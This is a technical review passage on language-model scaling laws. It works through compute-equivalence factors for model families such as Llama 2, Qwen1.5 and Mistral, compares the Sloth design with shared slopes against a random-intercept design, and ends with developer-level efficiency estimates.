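Slopes are lower in families whose best model is weak, a pattern that has little to do with efficiency. In all six families with a slope below 0.2, the best model scores 32% or less on MMLU, while in the other six it scores at least 60%. MMLU and GSM8K have the two largest weights in PC1, and weak models do no better than chance on either. A family of weak models can therefore raise its PC1 only through the other benchmarks. Once its models beat chance on both, a family gains on every benchmark. This probably explains part of the difference between OPT's slope of 0.13 and Llama 2's 0.52. Falcon has both weak and strong models, ranging from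 2.1 × 10²¹ to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and from 25% to 70% on MMLU, and it has the lowest R² in the table.

The straight-line assumption holds less well for the second and third components. For the second, R² is 0.99 for Pythia and 0.97 for Llama 2, but 0.47 for the first Llama, 0.08 for Qwen1.5 and zero for Falcon. A low R² can mean that the component doesn't change with compute, since a flat line explains no variation. But the second component also changes direction, rising with compute in Pythia and OPT and falling in Llama 2 and CodeLlama. It contrasts HellaSwag with mathematics and programming, and small models tend to improve on HellaSwag first. Falcon and Qwen1.5 both include very small and very large models, so a line fitted to either family may average a rise and a fall.

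To convert capability into compute, Ruan and colleagues combine the components into a single score for a chosen task. This score is again close to linear. On the four "emergent" tasks, the average R² within families is between 0.95 and 0.98, and for Llama 2 it is at least 0.98.

Families are also less uniform than the equation assumes. Falcon-40B was trained on 1 trillion tokens and Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion, and the Qwen1.5 models range from 2.4 to 4 trillion. Ruan and colleagues list this variation among the factors their assumptions leave out.

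### From capability to equivalent compute

A difference of 0.27 in PC1 means nothing to most readers. Ruan and colleagues therefore ask how many FLOPs a model from a reference family would have needed to match a given model. They start from the combined score for a task, P_m = βᵀS_m + α, which is the log-odds of the predicted accuracy. Within each family this score is again a straight line in log-compute:

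P_m = w_f log C_m + b_f

In practice the researchers skip θ_f and ν_f and fit the slope w_f and the intercept b_f directly, by regressing P on log C for the models of the reference family. Writing r for that family and solving for compute gives

log C̄_m = (P_m − b_r) / w_r

C̄_m is the reference-equivalent compute. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference because they considered it the most representative and widely used open family at the time. Dividing by the compute that the developer actually used gives the compute factor:

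F_m = C̄_m / C_m

If the factor F is 2, the reference family would have needed twice the compute to reach the same score. On a graph with log-compute along the bottom, log F is the horizontal distance from the model to the reference line.

The horizontal distance equals the vertical distance divided by w_r, the slope of the reference line. A small error in the score P therefore changes the compute multiple much more when the reference family improves slowly with compute than when it improves quickly.

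The weights β depend on the task, and so does the equivalent compute. Ruan and colleagues give one set of family lines for GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting. Setting the predicted accuracy to 50% and solving for compute gives 5.1 × 10²³ FLOPs for Llama 2, 8.5 × 10²³ for CodeLlama and 2.1 × 10²³ for Google's Gemma. At that score, the compute factor relative to Llama 2 is about 0.6 for CodeLlama and about 2.4 for Gemma, though the Gemma line is fitted to only two models.

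### A worked example with Llama and Qwen

The calculation is easiest to follow with one benchmark instead of the combined score, so P below is the log-odds of the MMLU score. Llama 2 is the reference family. Ruan and colleagues do not publish the resulting factors, but they can be calculated with simple arithmetic from the scores and compute in their table.

Llama-2 7B scores 43.8%, or −0.25 in log-odds, with 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs. Llama-2 70B scores 69.8%, or 0.84, with exactly ten times the compute. The line through the two models therefore has a slope of 1.09. With compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, its intercept is −2.34.

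Qwen1.5-7B scores 62.0%, which is 0.49 in log-odds. The formula gives

log C̄ = (0.49 + 2.34) / 1.09 ≈ 2.60

so the reference-equivalent compute is about 400 × 10²¹, or 4.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. Alibaba used about 1.7 × 10²³. The compute factor is 2.4.

| Model | Training compute (10²³ FLOPs) | MMLU | Llama-2-equivalent compute (10²³ FLOPs) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7 | 62.0% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
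| Qwen1.5-72B | 13.0 | 77.2% | 18.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.2 | 66.5% | 6.1 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3 70B | 63.0 | 79.2% | 24.2 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.6 | 54.3% | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Llama 3 measures as less efficient than Llama 2 because Meta over-trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The reference line is based on the Llama 2 models, which were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so compute increases along the line through larger models rather than longer training.

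A real Llama 2 model is close in size to the hypothetical one for Qwen1.5-7B. The hypothetical model would have about 33 billion parameters if trained on 2 trillion tokens with 4.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. Touvron and colleagues evaluated a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 62.6% on MMLU, and the line predicts 62.2%. The two sets of scores come from different evaluations, so some of that agreement is luck, but the line seems to work well between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

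There is no Llama 2 model above 70 billion parameters to check the fitted line against. Qwen1.5-72B and Llama-3 70B both score higher than any Llama 2 model, and their equivalent compute is respectively 2.2 and 2.9 times what Llama-2 70B used. Both factors therefore depend on extrapolating the line beyond its last point.

Llama-2 13B gives a rough measure of the noise. It belongs to the reference family and should have a factor of 1, but it lies above the line and gets 1.3. Fitting all three Llama 2 models by least squares lowers the slope slightly, to 1.05. The factors become 2.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, 1.4 for Qwen1.5-72B, 0.79 for Llama-3 8B and 0.38 for Llama-3 70B. The Llama 2 models get 0.88, 1.19 and 0.95. A factor of 0.8 is therefore hard to distinguish from 1 with these data, whereas 0.38 and 2.2 are outside the scatter of the reference family.

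The formal uncertainty is much larger. Three points leave one degree of freedom, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.7 to 2.8. This interval overstates the real uncertainty, because a negative slope would implausibly mean that Llama 2 gets worse with compute, and the 34-billion-parameter model supports a slope near 1. Its width still shows how much of the apparent precision comes from assuming that the line is right.

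### One family, many factors

The two Qwen1.5 models in the table have different factors, and the other sizes suggest that Qwen1.5's advantage over Llama 2 shrinks as the models get larger. On MMLU, the factor is 4.2 for the 1.8-billion-parameter model, 4.3 for 4 billion, 2.4 for both 7 and 14 billion, 1.8 for 32 billion and 1.4 for 72 billion.

This happens whenever two lines have different slopes. For a family g compared with a reference r, the factor at compute C is

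log F(C) = [(w_g − w_r) log C + (b_g − b_r)] / w_r

If the slopes are equal, the term with log C disappears and one factor describes the family at every scale. A line through all seven Qwen1.5 models has a slope of 0.75, compared with 1.09 for Llama 2, so the factor roughly halves for every tenfold increase in compute. The lines would cross at about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and Llama 2 would be more efficient beyond that point. No model from either family was trained with nearly that much compute, so the crossing reflects the method more than the models. A statement such as "Qwen1.5 is twice as efficient as Llama 2" still needs to include a compute level.

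PC1 gives similar results. The published lines for Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 give a factor of about 2.4 at the compute of Qwen1.5-7B and 1.7 at that of Qwen1.5-72B. This agreement is reassuring because PC1 also draws on seven other benchmarks. On the same measure, the first Llama and Llama 2 are equally efficient at 10²³ FLOPs, but Llama 2 is more efficient at higher compute because its line is steeper.

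When the slopes differ, the compute multiple also depends on which family is the reference. At the compute of Llama-2 7B, the Qwen1.5 line is 0.58 higher in log-odds. Dividing this gap by Llama 2's slope gives a factor of 3.4, which is how much more compute Llama 2 would need to match a Qwen1.5 model trained with that much compute. Dividing it by Qwen1.5's slope gives 5.9, which means Qwen1.5 could match Llama-2 7B with 5.9 times less compute.

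The choice of benchmark makes a larger difference than the choice of scale or reference. The next table repeats the calculation with a separate Llama 2 line for each benchmark, drawn through the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. The second MMLU column uses scores corrected for guessing, so that 25% counts as zero.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU, corrected for guessing | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
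| Qwen1.5-7B | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.58 | 8.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.0 |

Qwen1.5-7B is more efficient than Llama 2 on MMLU, much more efficient at programming and less efficient on HellaSwag. On HellaSwag it scores 78.5%, less than one percentage point above Llama-2 7B, with twice the compute. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it scores 34.8%, which is higher than Llama-2 70B. Llama-3 8B's efficiency multiple varies by about a factor of nine depending on the benchmark.

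Some of the spread comes from measurement error. Llama 2's HellaSwag line has a slope of only 0.68, so small errors in the score change the multiple a lot. One extra percentage point raises Qwen1.5-7B's factor by about 9% on MMLU and 22% on HellaSwag. For Llama-3 70B, which is close to HellaSwag's ceiling, the increase is nearly 40%. But a one-point error can't turn 0.58 into 2.4, so Alibaba's training recipe evidently helped more with exam questions and code than with choosing the right ending for a passage.

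Correcting for guessing matters less. It steepens the Llama 2 line to 1.49 per tenfold compute because it stretches low scores more than high ones. Qwen1.5-7B's multiple rises from 2.4 to 2.6 and Qwen1.5-72B's falls from 1.4 to 1.3, so the gap widens slightly. The source of the reference scores can matter more. With the MMLU results Meta reported for Llama 2, Qwen1.5-7B stays at 2.4 but Qwen1.5-72B rises from 1.4 to 1.7.

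PC1 averages over these differences, so its weights decide how much Qwen's strength in programming counts.

### Mistral's missing token counts

Ruan and colleagues' table lacks the denominator needed to calculate the compute factor for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a larger Mistral model. In a thread titled *Training data?* on Mistral 7B's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a commenter asked about the training data. The reply was that Mistral could not share details of the training or datasets because the field was so competitive.

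The equivalent compute can still be calculated from the score alone. A Llama 2 model would need about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute to match Mistral 7B's 64.2% on MMLU, nearly six times the compute of Llama 2 7B. If Mistral 7B, which has 7.3 billion parameters, had been exactly as efficient as Llama 2, it would have needed about 11 trillion training tokens to reach that score.

This calculation relates two unknowns, Mistral 7B's compute factor and its number of training tokens, but does not estimate how long Mistral trained the model. The factor equals about 11 divided by the number of tokens in trillions. It would be 5.6 with 2 trillion tokens, as for Llama 2, 2.8 with 4 trillion, and 1.4 with 8 trillion. Using other benchmarks would change all of these factors, because the break-even point is about 6 trillion tokens on HellaSwag and 15 trillion on HumanEval.

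The calculation also treats extra tokens as equivalent to extra parameters, which is doubtful for a model this small. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and scored only about two points higher than Mistral 7B on MMLU. A 7.3-billion-parameter model trained with the Llama 2 recipe might need well over 11 trillion tokens to match Mistral 7B, if it could at all.

Even a published token count would give only a compute factor at one size, not a slope.

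Mistral has since disclosed more about one model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* announces a 24-billion-parameter model and reports more than 81% accuracy on MMLU. According to Kowatek's *Mistral Small 3 brings open-source AI to the masses*, Mistral's Guillaume Lample told the news site VentureBeat that training used 8 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for similar models. Training compute is therefore C ≈ 6 × (24 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

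At an MMLU score of 81%, the Llama 2 line gives an equivalent compute of 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and a factor of about 2.7. Correcting for guessing lowers the factor to 2.1. This estimate is the best available for a Mistral model, but it is rough. Mistral reported the MMLU score itself and may have used a different test procedure from the one behind the Llama 2 leaderboard scores. The line is also extrapolated to 3.6 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, and the token count comes from an interview rather than technical documentation.

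The published numbers are harder to interpret for the smaller Ministral 3 models, released in December 2025. Mistral made them by repeatedly shrinking a 24-billion-parameter parent, Mistral Small 3.1, and training the smaller models to imitate it (distillation), using 1 to 3 trillion tokens per model. But in a public summary of the training content for the 8-billion-parameter version, Mistral AI (2026) ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion" text tokens. The larger figure may include the parent's data, since the summary lists Mistral Small 3.1 as a model that Ministral depends on, or it may measure the size of the dataset rather than the amount of text used in training.

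If the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on at most 3 trillion tokens, it used no more than 1.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. If it was trained on more than 10 trillion, it used at least 4.8 × 10²³, and its compute factor would be less than a third as large. Neither estimate includes the compute used to train the parent. Whether to count it depends on the purpose. A developer that already owns the parent cares about the additional compute, while someone comparing whole training recipes should include at least a share of the parent's. Ruan and colleagues suspect that Microsoft's Phi models appear efficient because of a similar omission, since the formula 6ND leaves out the compute that other models used to write Phi's training text.

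In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the estimate 6ND should use the active parameters. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports that Mistral Large 3, the company's largest open model, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Each trillion training tokens therefore takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Using the total parameters would make the model look about 16 times less efficient.

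Outsiders will probably not see the remaining gaps close soon. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives Mistral no points on whether it names its main public data sources, and notes that the company makes clear it does not provide information about its training data.

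## Should family efficiency be a slope, an intercept or a random effect?

The fits in the previous section gave every family its own slope and intercept. Qwen1.5 has seven models, enough for such a fit, but most families have only a few. Two later designs need fewer models per family. Sloth (Maia Polo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives all families the same slopes and lets only the intercept differ. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats the intercept as a random effect, meaning a draw from one distribution that all families share.

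The table shows how many numbers each design must estimate with 30 families and 12 benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues give the formulas for the second and third rows, and the other two rows use the same kind of count. The totals include constants that describe each benchmark, such as its difficulty.

| Design | Numbers specific to each family | Total for 30 families |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and intercept for each benchmark | 24 | 744 |
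| Shared slopes, intercept for each benchmark | 12 | 396 |
| Sloth with three skills | 3 | 159 |
| Random intercept with four skills | none | 78 |

The data can usually support little more than a family intercept for predicting the capability of larger models. It is less certain whether that intercept also measures efficiency well.

### Why separate slopes are unstable

Ruan and colleagues reduce the 24 numbers per family to six by using three capability scores instead of 12 benchmarks, but they still need at least two models per family.

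Even with two models, the estimated slope can be very poor. The Yi-1.5 family from 01.AI has models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens, so compute is proportional to size. A line through the two smaller models covers a 1.5-fold range of compute and must be extended almost fourfold further to reach the largest. The prediction for the largest model is 4.3 times the 9-billion-parameter model's result minus 3.3 times the 6-billion-parameter model's. If each result has an independent error of one unit, the prediction has an error of about 5.4 units. If the slope were known in advance, a prediction from the smallest model alone would have an error of one unit.

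### Shared slopes and a family intercept

Sloth starts from a few latent skills, as Ruan and colleagues do, but makes each skill depend directly on the resources used in training. For a model from family f with N parameters and D training tokens, the level of skill k is

θ_k = α_fk + β_k1 log N + β_k2 log D + β_k3 log N × log D

The intercept α_fk belongs to the family, while the three slopes β are the same for everyone. The skills then determine the expected score on benchmark j:

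score_j = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) × σ(λ_jᵀθ + b_j)

Here γ_j is the score from guessing, the loadings λ_j measure how much the benchmark depends on each skill, b_j sets its difficulty, and σ is an S-curve. In the basic version, σ is the inverse of the logit. In the full version, the researchers use a small neural network to fit a separate rising curve to each benchmark.

If β_k1 equals β_k2 and β_k3 is zero, the skill depends only on N × D, and therefore only on training compute. Otherwise, two models with the same compute can have different skills because one is larger and the other was trained on more text. This matters for Llama 3, which looked inefficient in the previous section partly because its extra compute went into training on more tokens.

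Maia Polo and colleagues added the product term after plotting scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) against model size. Pythia, trained on little data, hardly improved with size, while Qwen2, trained on much more, improved steeply. With the product term, the token count accounts for part of this difference, so that part needs no separate slope for each family. The difference could also partly reflect Pythia's models being weak enough to score near chance on both tests.

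To predict a large model's scores from one small model in the same family, the researchers include the small model in the fit. Its scores determine the family's intercept, since the other families largely determine the slopes. The researchers then keep that intercept and enter the large model's size and token count.

Llama 3 provides a simplified example, with log-compute as the only input and the MMLU scores that Ruan and colleagues collected. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.5%, or 0.69 in log-odds, and the 70-billion-parameter model used 8.75 times its compute. The predicted score for the larger model is 85% with the Llama 2 slope of 1.09 per tenfold increase in compute, and 80% with the Qwen1.5 slope of 0.75. The model actually scored 79%. The accuracy of a borrowed slope therefore depends on the families it comes from, which is why Sloth pools many of them.

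### How well Sloth predicts

The test data covered 30 families, or 53 if base and instruction-tuned versions count separately, and 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Maia Polo and colleagues held out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the scores of the held-out models. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned counterpart from the training data, and vice versa, so that the counterpart's scores could not inform the predictions. In a second round, they kept the family's two smallest models in the training data, which allowed the compute-based methods to fit a separate slope for the family.

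The table gives the errors for Yi-1.5, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks of the first leaderboard. For the two methods marked with an asterisk, the second column adds a family slope to the family intercept.

| Method | Smallest model seen | Two smallest seen |
|---|---|---|
| Log-compute, no family term | 11.0 | – |
| Log-compute with family term* | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Two principal components predicted from log-compute* | 3.5 | 9.0 |
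| Size and tokens, separately for each benchmark, with family intercept | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sloth, two skills, no family intercept | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Sloth, two skills, with family intercept | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Adding a family intercept to the compute law cut the error from 11.0 points to 2.3 in the first round. In the second, with a family slope as well, the error rose to 6.5, even though the method was fitted to one more model. The two rounds aren't fully comparable, because the first averages over the 9- and 34-billion-parameter models and the second covers only the larger one. But the methods that kept shared slopes did about equally well in both rounds, so the larger model being harder to predict probably explains little of the increase. For another family in the second round, the principal-component method missed by more than 43 points on average, while Sloth with two or more skills missed by 5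 to 6.

Across all families, Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of the version that treats each benchmark separately. Its advantage over that version is mainly that it is simpler, with three skills replacing 12 intercepts per family. But for DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models, Sloth missed by about 10 points with two or more skills, while plain log-compute with a family intercept missed by 7.

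For some benchmarks, Sloth predicted almost as well without a family intercept. The researchers suggest that a fit without the intercept could serve as a general law. For most uses, though, Sloth needs results from at least one model in the family.

A shared slope that is slightly wrong for every family can still predict better than separate slopes that are right on average but very noisy, so good predictions don't show that the true slopes are equal. The results for Yi-1.5 therefore support shared slopes more strongly as a forecasting tool than as a description of how families differ.

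### Evidence from borrowed scaling laws

Choshen and colleagues test borrowing across families more directly in their experiments on training loss, where borrowed constants worked well for OLMo and badly for OPT. Their law has one constant for the lowest reachable loss, two for the effect of model size and two for the effect of training tokens. They borrowed only the two size constants and fitted the other three to measurements made during training at a single model size. The borrowed constants worked for most families but failed for T5-Pile, which has a different architecture from the rest.

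As a baseline, the researchers also assumed that each family's largest model would be no better than its best smaller one. This gave an average error of 18% across families. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, borrowed constants gave an error below 18% only when the researchers extrapolated from the 30-billion-parameter model. The error was larger from 13 billion parameters and largest from 8.7 billion, so borrowing constants seems least safe when extrapolating to much larger models.

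The five constants also vary together. Three principal components account for 99.49% of their variation across families, mainly because the two constants for model size are closely linked, as are the two for tokens. Choshen and colleagues conclude that scaling laws may need fewer free parameters than researchers usually give them. If that holds for benchmarks too, a sensible compromise would be to let slopes vary but tie each family's slope to its intercept.

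However, part of the link could be an artefact of fitting. One constant sets the curve's height at a model size of one parameter, and the other sets how fast the curve falls. The data lie at millions or billions of parameters, so an error in the rate produces a matching error in the height, just as a steeper line through the Llama 2 scores would have a lower intercept.

Another way to avoid borrowing is to collect more data on the family itself. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests models on benchmark questions with different levels of hints, so a few small models supply many measurements. For each family, the researchers fit one law in compute and hint level to the smallest models, then set the hint level to zero to predict how the larger models will do without hints. This method requires new evaluations, whereas Sloth can use public results.

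### A random intercept

Cai and colleagues, who include all five researchers behind Sloth, keep its shared slopes. In their notation the skills of a model from family l are

θ = α_l + βᵀx

where x contains log size, log tokens and their product. The difference is that α_l is no longer a set of free constants. It comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one for each skill. The fitting procedure averages over all the values α_l could take, so the number of parameters does not grow with the number of families. Once the researchers have fitted the model, they work out which values of α_l are plausible for a given family in light of its scores. Statisticians call the result a posterior distribution.

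The design suits their data, which contain 285 models from 170 families, an average of 1.7 per family. Giving each family its own intercept for each of four skills would add 680 parameters. The second version of the leaderboard has results for 215 of the models and the first for 168, so only 98 have results from both. The researchers handle the missing scores by assuming that, among models with the same skills, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been, though they acknowledge that this assumption may fail.

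Benchmark scores lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers model them with a beta distribution, which has the same limits. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where μ is the expected score and φ measures how closely the benchmark's scores follow the model. With φ = 100, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 3 points at 90%. Ordinary regression would assume the same noise at every expected score and could predict scores above 100%.

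Latent skills also need a fixed meaning. One could mix mathematics and common sense into two new skills, change the loadings to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. In Sloth, the researchers choose among the equivalent solutions after the fit and then name the skills by looking at the loadings. Their "instruction following" skill is clear with three skills but not with two or four. Cai and colleagues instead choose four anchor benchmarks in advance and allow each to depend on one skill only:

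- MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, for mathematics
- IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, for instruction following
- HellaSwag for common sense
- BIG-Bench Hard for logical and linguistic reasoning

They chose four skills because the Akaike information criterion improved sharply up to three and levelled off after four. Anchors make the skills easier to interpret, but using them means assuming that HellaSwag, for example, measures only common sense.

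### How shrinkage works

A random intercept pulls each family's estimate towards the average of all families. This is called shrinkage, and it is strongest where the data are thin. Suppose that a single skill varies across families with a variance of 1 and that each model gives one measurement of its family's intercept, also with an error variance of 1. For a family with n models, the estimate is

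estimated α = n / (n + 1) × average measurement

With a random effect, a family with one model that lies 1.2 above the shared line gets an estimate of 0.6, while a family with five models that average 1.2 above it gets 1.0. The remaining uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 0.71 for the first family and 0.41 for the second. With free intercepts, both families would get 1.2, and a ranking of many families would tend to put small families with one lucky result at the top.

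Shrinkage also makes an exceptional family look more ordinary than it is if the family has released only one model. It reduces errors on average, which is what a forecaster wants, but someone judging whether a particular new recipe is a breakthrough should look at the posterior's width as well as its centre.

That width may be too small. The equation for θ has no term for an individual model, so it assigns identical skills to any two models of the same family with the same size and token count. If one training run goes unusually well, the fit attributes the gain to the whole family. It also treats all 12 of a model's scores as independent evidence about the family, although an unusual run would probably affect many of them. Kearns's model, by contrast, includes a residual for each model.

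A random intercept also requires assuming that a family's efficiency is unrelated to its inputs, which free intercepts do not. This assumption is doubtful, because newer families tend to have both more training tokens and better recipes. If so, the estimated effect of tokens will include some of the improvement from recipes, and the intercepts of newer families will be too low. This error most affects comparisons of families from different periods. Free intercepts avoid it because the slopes then come only from comparisons within families. But a family with one model then adds no information about the slopes, and many of the 170 families have only one.

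### Prediction intervals and comparisons of families

Sloth gives a single predicted score, while the random-effects model also gives a range. Cai and colleagues compute this range by repeatedly drawing plausible values for the fitted parameters and the family's intercept, simulating a score each time, and taking the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

They tested this on large or mid-sized models from families such as Qwen2, Yi-1.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, with smaller versions in the training data. The intervals contained nearly all the actual scores. Most were narrow, except on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories), where scores do not rise cleanly with model size. They found that most of the width comes from scatter in the scores and less from uncertainty about the parameters, so data from more families would narrow the intervals only a little.

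The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Several of the test models are base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so their results are not independent. The test shows that the ranges are reasonable for larger versions of known families, but it is weaker evidence about families with an unusual recipe.

Posterior distributions also give the probability that one family is better than another at a given skill. The published example compares Yi-1.5 with Yi-1.5-chat, the version tuned for conversation. The chat family is clearly better at following instructions and differs little in the other three skills. Since 01.AI tuned it for that purpose, the comparison mostly confirms that the method can detect a known difference. The exact probabilities deserve some caution because the model treats the two families as independent draws, even though one is a modified copy of the other.

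### The analogy with economics

Both methods borrow from the economics of production. A production function relates a firm's output to its inputs, such as labour and capital. Sloth's equation is a version of the translog function, in which output depends on the logarithms of the inputs and on their products. Here the inputs are parameters and training tokens, and the output is a skill. (The full translog function also contains the square of each logarithm, which Sloth leaves out.)

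A stochastic frontier adds the idea of a best attainable output. In its simplest form,

log output = frontier(inputs) + v − u, with u ≥ 0

Here v is ordinary noise, which can be positive or negative, and u is inefficiency, which can only lower output. A firm with u = 0.22 produces about 80% of what best practice would produce with the same inputs. Cai and colleagues refer to this literature when they describe α_l as a family's efficiency in converting inputs into outputs.

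Two factories with the same workers and machines can produce different amounts, and economists attribute the difference to everything they haven't measured. The intercept is similar in that, according to Maia Polo and colleagues, it absorbs hidden factors such as data quality and training after the main run. A high intercept therefore shows that a family did well for its size and token count, but not which of these factors was responsible.

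Neither method estimates a frontier. In the random-effects model, α_l is centred on zero and measures how far a family is above or below the average family, whereas u = 0 in a frontier model means that no improvement is possible. In Sloth, the intercepts are free constants with no upper limit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* is closer to a frontier model because it fits the upper boundary of scores.

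One could convert the intercepts into efficiency scores by measuring each family's distance from the best one. But the reference point would then depend on a single family, whose result might be lucky, and every other family's score would fall whenever a better one appeared. Latent skill also has no natural zero, so 80% of the maximum doesn't have the clear meaning it has for factory output. The difference in skill has to be translated into compute before it means anything.

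### What a shared slope hides

The translation is simple when skills depend on log-compute alone and all families have the same slope β. The compute factor of family g relative to a reference family r then reduces to

log F = (α_g − α_r) / β

Using one factor for every scale makes comparisons easy to report but can hide real differences. Qwen1.5's MMLU factor, for example, falls from about 4 for its small models to 1.4 for the largest. A shared-slope fit using Llama 2's slope would give about 2.5 for all of them, which is too low for the small models and too high for the largest, although some of the trend may be noise.

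Both methods enter size and tokens separately, so even a shared slope doesn't give a single factor. The figures below use the slopes published by Cai and colleagues to express an advantage of one standard deviation in α_l as extra inputs, for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens.

| Skill | Equivalent increase in tokens | Equivalent increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
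| Mathematics | 3.4-fold | 9-fold |
| Common sense | 26-fold | 3.4-fold |

Training compute is proportional to each input, so matching the same advantage in mathematics takes 3.4 times the compute if the reference family adds tokens and 9 times if it adds parameters. Anyone reporting a compute factor from such a model should specify which input changes.

The shared slopes are also uncertain. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, a skill that includes mathematics in their fit, depends mainly on model size, while Cai and colleagues found that mathematics depends more on training tokens. For a budget of 1.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, Sloth predicts the best reasoning from 72 billion parameters and 0.45 trillion tokens. For 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, Cai and colleagues' model predicts the best mathematics from 2.8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In each allocation, one of the two numbers is at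 a limit the researchers set.

The two skills are not identical, since Sloth's reasoning skill also covers BIG-Bench Hard, for which Cai and colleagues likewise favour larger models. Still, the two studies make opposite recommendations for improving at mathematics, despite using overlapping data and nearly the same equation. Because both studies use the same slopes for all families, each recommendation applies to every family, whatever its recipe.

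### What counts as a family

Both studies put a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different families. In Maia Polo and colleagues' data, for instance, Dolphin models made by tuning Qwen2 have their own intercept. The main reason for the separation is that the effect of tuning on a model is hard to predict, as Cai and colleagues note, so a single intercept would mix very different results.

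A base family's intercept reflects the recipe of the main training run, while a tuned family's also reflects everything the developer did afterwards. The token count usually covers only the main run, so a tuned family can look more efficient because the fit ignores some of its inputs. In Sloth, tuning changes the instruction-following skill more than size or tokens do, so ranking developers on that skill largely compares their tuning. The effect of tuning on the reasoning skill varied between families.

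Treating tuned versions as separate families also affects shrinkage. If only one tuned version of a model has results, the random-effects design pulls its estimate towards the average of all 170 families, although its own base model would be a much better guide. A nested design would solve this by giving each base family an intercept and each tuned version a smaller deviation from it. A further level could represent the developer, although studies of developers often use a fixed effect instead.

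The same approach could let slopes vary without estimating each family's slope separately. Each slope would be drawn from a shared distribution, so the estimate for a family with seven models would depend mostly on its own data, while the estimate for a family with two would stay close to the average. Cai and colleagues propose family-specific slopes as future work, and suggest that base and tuned models may gain differently from extra parameters or tokens. Estimating how much slopes vary requires families with several models, and the public leaderboards contain few of those.

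## How large are the gaps between developers?

Because there are few large families, Mertens and colleagues estimate one efficiency effect per developer instead of one per family. Most of their 809 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and none of them reason at length before answering. The researchers added proprietary models and some large open ones from other sources, including 87 whose scores come from TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro. Developers reported some of those 87 scores themselves.

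The researchers estimate a separate effect for each of ten developers: DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia. They divide all others into three groups by the average training compute of their models. The group with the lowest average, "small other developers", is the baseline.

### From a regression to a compute factor

The regression has one slope for everyone:

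logit(score) = constant + β log C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The score is a model's MMLU-Pro result, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute, estimated with the usual 6ND. The three release periods run from late 2022 to early 2025 and last nine to twelve months each. Without these periods, a developer that released most of its models late would look efficient because the whole field had improved. The developer effects stayed similar when the researchers used quarterly periods or a smooth monthly trend instead.

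The estimated slope β is 0.789, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. As with family intercepts under a shared slope, dividing a developer effect v by β gives the logarithm of the compute factor M, here relative to small developers:

M = 10^(v / 0.789)

Meta's effect is 0.535, which gives M = 10^0.678, or about 4.8. A typical small developer would need about 4.8 times Meta's compute to reach the same score in the same period. The last column of the table gives the range of M for effects within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, assuming the slope is exact.

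| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 4.8 | 1 to 23 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 2 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
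| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | about 60 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | about 60 | 41 to 92 |

All ten developers have higher estimated compute efficiency than the small ones, but the ranges for DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Qwen overlap so much that their order means little. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the data are compatible with values from a fifth to several hundred times a small developer's efficiency.

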